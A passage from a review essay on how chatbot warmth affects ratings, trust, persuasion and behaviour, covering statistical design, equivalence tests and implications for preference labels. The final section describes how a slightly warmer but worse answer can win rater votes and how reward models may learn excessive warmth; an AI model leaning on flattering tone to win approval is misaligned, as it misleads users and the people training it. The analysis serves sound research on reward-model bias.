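| 200 | 12 | 60 | 0.060 | 0.17 |
| 400 | 6 | 60 | 0.058 | 0.16 |

Doubling the number of raters on the same six items barely reduces the standard error. Even an unlimited number of raters couldn't bring it below $0.3/\sqrt{6}$, or about 0.122. Drawing each rater's six items from a pool of 60 nearly halves the standard error without giving any rater more work, though someone has to write and audit 54 more items.

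Several of the studies described earlier used very few items. Yazan and colleagues used six questions and Cheng and colleagues used four quarrels, so their results could change with a different set. Ouyang and colleagues averaged the ratings over the three similar screens in each condition, so their test generalises to other students but not to other screens or replies. They acknowledge that a mixed model could have accounted for the differences between screens. Using few items is common in psychology. Judd and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of research on detecting lies, in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 people for them to judge.

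Ignoring item variation makes results from a small set of items look much more precise than they are. In the first row of the table, leaving out the middle term would give a standard error of 0.061 instead of 0.137. If warmth had no average effect across all the questions the researcher cares about, the result would still be "significant" about 38% of the time. With 400 raters the figure would rise to 51%, because the extra raters measure the peculiarities of the six items more precisely. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found in simulations that false positives can be at least ten times as common as intended in extreme cases.

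The mistake also distorts planning. *Close to the same* calculated that 350 participants and 26 items gave 78% power (the chance of detecting the expected effect). A standard calculation that considered only the participants gave 100%.

The formula also gives the loss of precision from showing each rater only one tone. The raters' general harshness then no longer cancels out, which adds $4\omega^2/R$ to $SE^2$, where $\omega$ is the standard deviation of that harshness. If $\omega$ is 0.6, the standard error for 200 raters and 60 items rises from 0.073 to 0.112, and it takes about 580 raters to bring it back to 0.073. This design may be worth the extra raters when the aim is to learn how customers will react to one chatbot.

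Side-by-side ratings reduce $\sigma$ because they cancel a rater's liking for a particular answer's content. Such personal tastes can be strong. In a study of facial attractiveness cited by Judd and colleagues, they accounted for 33% of the variation in ratings, while the raters' shared preferences for some faces over others accounted for 26%.

In *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, Brysbaert and Stevens (2018) recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition, such as 40 people and 40 stimuli, for reaction-time experiments, where each response takes about a second. Someone who had to read and judge 40 medical answers in each tone would be tired long before the end. For a tone experiment, it makes more sense to recruit more raters and give each a few items from a large pool.

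A small pilot study can provide rough values for $\tau_R$, $\tau_I$ and $\sigma$, but six items are too few to estimate $\tau_I$ well. The estimate may even be zero by chance, which would make the main study look far more precise than it is. A researcher without good data should try several plausible values. Anyone repeating a tone experiment should also write new items, as *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends, because reusing the same six would reproduce their peculiarities.

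### Showing that tone makes no difference

To claim that tone has no effect, a researcher needs an equivalence test, which asks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. As in a manipulation check, the researcher chooses a limit, $\delta$, before seeing the data. The usual procedure then runs two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that the effect is $\delta$ or more and the other against the possibility that it is $-\delta$ or less. Passing both at the 5% level is the same as having a 90% confidence interval that lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$:

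$$-\delta < \hat\tau - 1.645\,SE \quad\text{and}\quad \hat\tau + 1.645\,SE < \delta$$

Suppose the equivalence limit is 0.2 and the estimated tone effect is 0.05. With 200 raters and 60 items, the interval runs from −0.07 to 0.17, so the study supports equivalence. With the same raters but only six items, it runs from −0.18 to 0.28 and the test fails. It would fail even if the estimate were zero, because the interval would extend 0.23 in each direction. Adding raters could never bring that figure below 0.2.

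The limit should be based on the decision that depends on the result. For example, a developer might ask how large a tone effect would have to be to change which answers the reward model scores highest.

Careless raters make equivalence easier to find, because random or uniform ratings push every difference towards zero. In a follow-up experiment, Broukhim and colleagues used two one-sided tests to compare people who heard the earlier conversation read aloud in a single voice with people who read it as text. Both groups heard the responses they were rating. The groups were equivalent in how far apart two ratings had to be before people named a winner. But the raters who heard the conversation barely agreed with one another. Their reliability was 0.03, compared with 0.31 for audio raters in the main study, and the researchers traced the low agreement to some people who hardly distinguished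 between the responses. The two groups' results still matched after the researchers removed the faster half of these raters, which makes the finding more credible.

A tone experiment can include some wrong answers to check whether raters are paying attention. If raters score correct answers well above wrong ones but score warm and neutral answers alike, inattention is unlikely to explain the lack of a tone effect.

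Opposite effects on different items can average out to nearly zero, just as opposite effects on different raters can. If the average effect is exactly zero and $\tau_I$ is 0.3, warmth still raises or lowers the ratings of about a third of items by more than 0.3. A researcher who claims that tone makes no difference should therefore report $\tau_I$ with the result of the equivalence test.

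## What the experiments found about trust, persuasion and behaviour

Raters usually prefer kind answers. The experiments had mixed results on whether people also trust those answers more, find them more convincing or act on them more often. The results differ partly because many of the chatbots gave different advice or reasons in each tone.

### Changing people's minds

In one of the better-controlled experiments, warmth sometimes made an argument less persuasive. For *Personalized to Persuade*, researchers told 407 people in the UK about an invented city that floods. Experts had recommended a budget to cover the risks of a new flood barrier, at the expense of other public services. Participants said whether they approved the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the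 risks. Afterwards, participants gave both judgments again.

Every assistant used the same prepared counterarguments. The warm one also praised the questions and added emoji. Half of the assistants, warm and neutral alike, tailored their explanations to the participant's job, studies or hobbies. The average fall in confidence in the experts, which measures persuasion, was:

| | Untailored answers | Tailored answers |
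|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11.5 | 4.4 |
| Warm | 4.0 | 8.2 |

In the main statistical model, warmth lowered persuasion by 7.16 points when answers were untailored (p = .031). It seemed to raise persuasion by about 4 points when answers were tailored, but that gain was not significant. The difference between the two effects was significant (p = .017). Averaged over both kinds of answer, warmth lowered persuasion by 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 6.5 to a gain of 2.8, so the data don't show that warmth makes chatbots less persuasive in general.

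Even the narrower result is fragile. The standardized effect was −.150, and the researchers calculate that their sample gave them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of .20 or more. With a standard error of .070, they had only about a 57% chance of detecting a true effect of .15. To be significant, an estimate had to exceed about .137 in absolute size. If the true effect were .07, any significant estimate in the right direction would be at least about twice the true size.

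Easier wording may explain part of the effect. When the researchers added readability to the model, the estimate shrank from −.150 to −.096 and was no longer statistically significant (p = .263). Adding length alone changed nothing. The readability adjustment is unreliable, though, because the instructions to sound warm had also made the answers easier to read.

Tailoring also changed how warm the assistants seemed. Instructing them to be warm raised perceived warmth from 4.24 to 5.37 on a seven-point scale when answers were untailored, but only from 4.73 to 5.46 when they were tailored. This smaller difference could weaken the effect of warmth, but could not change it from negative to positive. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that remarks about someone's job suit a warm assistant and seem out of place from a neutral one.

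Bluntness fared badly in an experiment that included a colder condition. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, asked 158 Americans to imagine that they were about to ignore good advice. One scenario involved a person with high blood pressure who was planning a fast-food dinner. Participants told a chatbot their plan, and GPT-4o replied in one of three styles. The direct chatbot said what they should and should not do, and the polite one made a suggestion. A third let its disapproval slip out, as if by accident, and then corrected itself. Participants rated the replies on seven-point scales:

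| | Direct | Polite | Slips of the tongue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |

Psychologists call this kind of resentment reactance. People who feel that someone is restricting their choices resist even good advice. The gap of 0.82 in persuasiveness is about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large. Cox and colleagues analysed the two ratings from each participant as if they came from different people, which overstates their precision, but a gap this large would probably remain in a better analysis.

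However, the replies differed in much more than politeness. One direct reply told the user not to buy a larger television and to save the money, without giving a reason. A polite reply suggested "perhaps" trying vegetables and grains, and added that this could be healthier. Either the added reason or the freedom to refuse a weaker recommendation could have made the polite reply more persuasive. Participants also only rated how persuasive the message was, and did not choose a dinner.

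### Liking, trust and usefulness

Warmth hardly affected trust in the flood-budget experiment. It raised emotional trust, meaning how comfortable people felt relying on the assistant, by 0.03 points on a seven-point scale, and lowered what the researchers call competent trust by 0.07. The published standard errors give intervals of −0.27 to 0.33 and −0.33 to 0.19 respectively, so an average effect of half a point is very unlikely. The name "competent trust" is misleading because its three questions are about the assistant's honesty, bias and integrity, so they can't show whether warmth made it seem less capable.

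Experiments with less control over content have found larger effects. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (115 participants, mostly students), 58 people talked to a chatbot whose prompt set its warmth and its competence to minimal, medium or maximal. Each person met all nine combinations and rated the chatbot after each one on seven-point scales. The effects of going from minimal to maximal were:

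| Rating | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | +1.31 | Not significant |
| Trust | +0.60 | +2.31 |
| Usefulness | +0.53 | +3.02 |

Warmth made the chatbot seem much more human but only a little more trustworthy. Competence affected trust almost four times as much as warmth did. Nobody knows whether the two scales cover comparable ranges, so this result does not establish that people care four times as much about competence. A chatbot told to show minimal competence may have given terrible answers, while one told to show minimal warmth may only have been brisk.

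The prompts also affected what the chatbot said, so better content may explain some of the extra trust in the warm versions. Each participant met every combination, so they could compare a cold chatbot with the friendly one they had just used. The same two problems affect the gain of 0.79 points in trust that Ouyang and colleagues found with their medical chatbot. The statistical model also treated the effect of warmth as the same for everyone, which probably makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

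The other 57 participants encountered chatbots that varied in empathy. Cognitive empathy, or recognizing what someone is going through, raised trust by about half a point. Affective empathy, or sharing the person's feelings, had no detectable effect on trust (p = .579). A chatbot usually has to address someone's situation to show that it understands it, which changes the content, whereas sharing a feeling is closer to a change in tone alone.

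A much larger trial separates liking from usefulness more clearly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI every weekday for four weeks. The researchers steered the model to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. Participants rated their version on 100-point scales after each conversation. Comparing the warm versions with the cold ones gives these differences:

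| Rating | Warm minus cold | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | 5.4 to 9.5 |
| Likeable | +5.4 | 3.4 to 7.5 |
| Helpful | +0.2 | −1.9 to 2.3 |

The helpfulness result is good evidence that the warm and cold versions seemed about equally useful, since the interval makes a difference of more than 2 points out of 100 unlikely. It is weaker evidence about tone, because the content was not held fixed. The warm versions talked about themselves and claimed to have had experiences, and every conversation developed differently. If the warm versions gave slightly worse advice, for example, that could have hidden a small benefit of their tone.

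People may also trust a pleasant adviser whose advice is worse. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) in which users trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, although its advice was objectively worse. Extroversion isn't the same as warmth. The advice also changed along with the manner, so the experiment can't show how much the manner alone affected trust.

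### Decisions and behaviour

The flood-budget assistant changed many decisions, but its tone had no detectable effect on them. After the conversation, 57% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it, while only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approval. Among those who first approved it and received untailored answers, 60% switched with the neutral assistant and 58% with the warm one. Each of these groups had only about 70 people, so a rough 95% interval for the effect of warmth on the switching rate runs from a fall of 19 percentage points to a rise of 13, and the experiment could easily have missed an effect large enough to matter.

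A yes-or-no answer also gives less information than a rating out of 100. Someone whose confidence in the experts falls from 80 to 70 may still approve the budget.

Physical activity would be a more convincing outcome, but the best attempt to measure it had far too few participants. Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, built three versions of a WhatsApp coach that encouraged people to walk more. One was instructed not to be empathetic, another had GPT-4o's ordinary empathy, and the third followed a scheme based on how health professionals answer patients. Participants used a different version each week for six weeks, trying each one twice. Of the 33 people who started, only 13 remained in the analysis.

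Those 13 participants could hardly tell the versions apart. On average they rated the unempathetic coach at 4.62 for empathy and the most empathetic one at 4.96, a difference that was not significant. Some said afterwards that they had not cared whether an exercise coach was empathetic. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored the conversations independently of the participants' opinions, rated the unempathetic coach lower on all three measures of empathy, so the texts did differ.

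Average steps, intention to follow the advice and confidence in being able to follow it also didn't differ significantly. Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that empathy works without people noticing it. Their main evidence is that intention (p = .031) and confidence (p = .047) rose faster over the study with the most empathetic coach than with the unempathetic one. But they tested several outcomes, and neither result would stay significant after a Bonferroni correction for even two tests. The daily step count rose by 99 during an average week with the most empathetic coach and fell by 96 with the unempathetic one, but the margins of roughly 800 and 1,300 steps are too wide to show whether empathy made anyone walk more.

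With 13 people who each try both versions, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.84 standard deviations, which is larger than most plausible tone effects. The sample therefore can't show that empathy doesn't matter, either. Li and colleagues also found that conversations Gemini rated as warmer received higher usefulness ratings. This correlation doesn't establish that warmth caused the higher ratings, because a user who reports good progress may both receive a more enthusiastic reply and find the coach more useful.

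Dropout is another hint, but a weak one. Half the people who dropped out had last talked to the unempathetic coach, a third to the ordinary one and a sixth to the most empathetic one. If these fractions represent 9, 6 and 3 people, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 22% of the time.

The month-long trial of relationship-seeking AI had enough participants to detect small effects, and it found more attachment to the warm versions. These versions raised self-reported reliance, which covered acting on the AI's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it, by 2.7 points out of 100 (p = .042). They also raised participants' stated intention to seek AI companionship in future by 5.8 points. The researchers also observed behaviour at the end, when participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. Overall, 44% did so, and the rate did not differ significantly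 between the warm and cold versions. After a month, the trial found no detectable benefit of warmth for emotional or social health.

### Whether coldness looks intelligent

People might like a cold speaker less but respect them more. The psychologist Teresa Amabile tested a version of this idea in *Brilliant but Cruel* (1983), using excerpts from book reviews. According to the abstract, which *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent* reprints, she used real positive and negative reviews, as well as versions edited to change how positive or negative they were but not their content. Readers judged the negative reviewers to be more intelligent, competent and expert, but less likeable, even when independent judges thought the positive review's content was better and more forceful.

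Hot Air's *A sad fact of life* (2014) describes how Amabile showed 55 students excerpts from two reviews by the same reviewer, each in a positive and a negative version. Editing the reviews gave her much better control than comparing ordinary reviews would have. But whether a book is good is itself a claim, so the versions differed in content as well as tone. The students may have admired the reviewer for finding faults rather than for being unkind. The experiment also used only two reviews, which is a tiny sample.

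By contrast, Kim and Goodman's later work on shopping, *Are Critics More Credible?*, found that people considered negative reviewers less credible and less persuasive than positive ones. They attribute this to a norm of positivity, because the effect disappeared when people had little reason to expect a positive review, such as when the product came from a new brand. Readers of literary criticism may expect harsh verdicts, which could explain why the two findings differ.

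If expectations matter, Amabile's result probably won't carry over to chatbots, since people are used to friendly ones. Another difference is that a harsh review attacks a book, whereas a cold chatbot is curt with the reader. Participants who received orders from Cox and colleagues' direct chatbot became angrier and found it less convincing. But they did not rate its intelligence, so people may still think a cold chatbot is clever even if they refuse to do what it says.

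### Why the results conflict

Differences in content are the simplest explanation. The table starts with the experiments that controlled content best:

| Experiment | Control of content | Effect of the warmer version |
|---|---|---|
| *Personalized to Persuade* | Firm: same arguments, but easier wording | Less persuasion if untailored; no clear change in trust or decisions |
| Yazan and colleagues | Firm at first: rewritten answers, then open chat | More agreement, with considerable uncertainty |
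| Cheng and colleagues | Partial: same verdict, milder criticism | Little change in people's belief that they were right |
| Cox and colleagues | Loose: same goal, different reasons and firmness | More persuasive, less anger |
| *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* | Loose: prompts set what the chatbot said | More human-like, slightly more trusted |
| *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* | Loose: open conversation | More liked, no more helpful |
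| Li and colleagues | Loose: same topics, open conversation | Too few people to tell |

The clearest gains in trust and persuasion come from experiments that controlled content loosely, so better content may explain some of them. But there are only a few experiments, and they differ in many other ways.

The starting point probably matters too. Even the neutral flood-budget assistants already seemed fairly friendly. In the student experiment, the gains in human-likeness and trust came almost entirely between minimal and medium warmth. In the month-long trial, people found the moderately warm version the most engaging, and the warmest one did less well. With the model's default at zero, the steering ran from −1 (coldest) to 1 (warmest), and engagement peaked at 0.5. An invented curve with the same peak shows how this could produce conflicting results:

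$$\text{liking} = 70 - 4(\lambda - 0.5)^2$$

Here $\lambda$ is the amount of warmth. Liking rises from 61 for the coldest version to 69 for the default. The moderately warm version scores one point higher than the default, and the warmest scores the same as the default. Researchers could therefore correctly report a large benefit, a small one or none, depending on which versions they compared. However, this curve describes only how much people like a chatbot, and its persuasiveness need not follow the same pattern.

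The importance of the task is a less convincing explanation. According to the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion, people who care about a question weigh the arguments, and people who don't are more easily swayed by cues such as a pleasant manner. Warmth should then help most when little is at stake, yet it did not help in the invented city, where nothing was at stake. *Personalized to Persuade* suggests that the budget question called for accuracy, which would favour an assistant that seemed cold but competent. It also suggests that decisions stayed the same because a wrong one had no personal consequences. These explanations are hard to combine, since people with nothing to lose have less reason to be accurate. An experiment that offered some participants a large reward for a correct decision could test both.

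Warmth may also matter more in conversations about personal problems than in those about facts. The student experiment assigned people to discuss biology, American history, healthy living or relationship advice, and according to its abstract, the personal topics amplified the effects. But in the main results, topic explained little of the variation in ratings, and no difference between two topics remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Only about 15 people discussed each topic with the chatbots that varied in warmth, so the experiment had little chance of finding such a difference. It is still reasonable to expect sympathy to matter more when someone is upset.

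Suspicion of flattery is the explanation that fits the flood-budget result least well. The idea is that praise from an assistant with a case to make looks like a sales technique. If so, people should have thought the assistant less honest. Among those who received untailored answers, the ratings for honesty, integrity and lack of bias averaged 5.09 for the neutral assistant and 4.87 for the warm one. In the main model, each point on this scale went with 3.48 points of persuasion. Even if that relationship were causal, the drop in perceived honesty would explain only

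$$(5.09 - 4.87) \times 3.48 \approx 0.8$$

points of a loss of more than 7. Sun and Wang and Cheng and colleagues found signs that warmth hurts a chatbot that agrees with the user and helps one that doesn't. The flood-budget assistant argued against a budget that 71% of participants had approved, so by that pattern warmth should have helped it. The researchers did not ask whether the assistant seemed manipulative, which would have been a better test. Emoji may have caused the loss instead, because earlier research found that they make people seem less competent in formal settings.

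Much of the conflict between the findings disappears when the outcomes are considered separately. A chatbot can be more likeable, no more helpful and less persuasive. These are different judgments, so a rise in one is not evidence that the others rose too.

### Consequences for preference labels

A preference label combines these judgments into one choice. Suppose a rater's overall score gave equal weight to likeability and helpfulness. Given the differences measured in the month-long trial, a warm model would score 2.8 points higher than a cold one, with only 0.1 points coming from helpfulness. A developer who saw only the overall score could conclude that the warm model was more useful. Asking raters about helpfulness separately would show how little it contributed to the gap, unless their liking for the answer also influenced that rating.

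Developers usually collect labels after one answer or one short conversation, but people's reactions to warmth can change with longer use. In the month-long trial, the warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. People grew tired of the warm versions and came to like the cold ones more than they had at first. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* points out that first-session ratings therefore overestimate how much people will approve of warmth later. Developers could check this by asking some raters to use each model for several weeks.

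Training can also make a model warmer than people like. If raters mostly compare cold answers with moderately warm ones, a reward model may learn that warmer is better and give its highest scores to answers warmer than any the raters saw. Including some excessively warm answers in the comparisons could help the reward model learn where the benefit stops.

The dominance of competence in the student experiment might seem reassuring, since it suggests that raters would choose a good cold answer over a bad warm one. But developers often have to choose between answers of similar quality, and tone counts for more there. Suppose that warmth adds 0.3 to an answer's score in the Bradley–Terry model. These are the shares of votes that the worse answer would get:

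| Quality gap | Both answers plain | Worse answer warm |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 12% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 45% | 52% |

Warmth makes little difference when one answer is much better than the other, but when the gap in quality is small, the worse answer wins most of the votes if it is warmer. The effect depends on the gap that raters can see. If a serious error is too subtle for them to notice, the two answers will seem almost equally good, and a little warmth could be enough to make the wrong one win.
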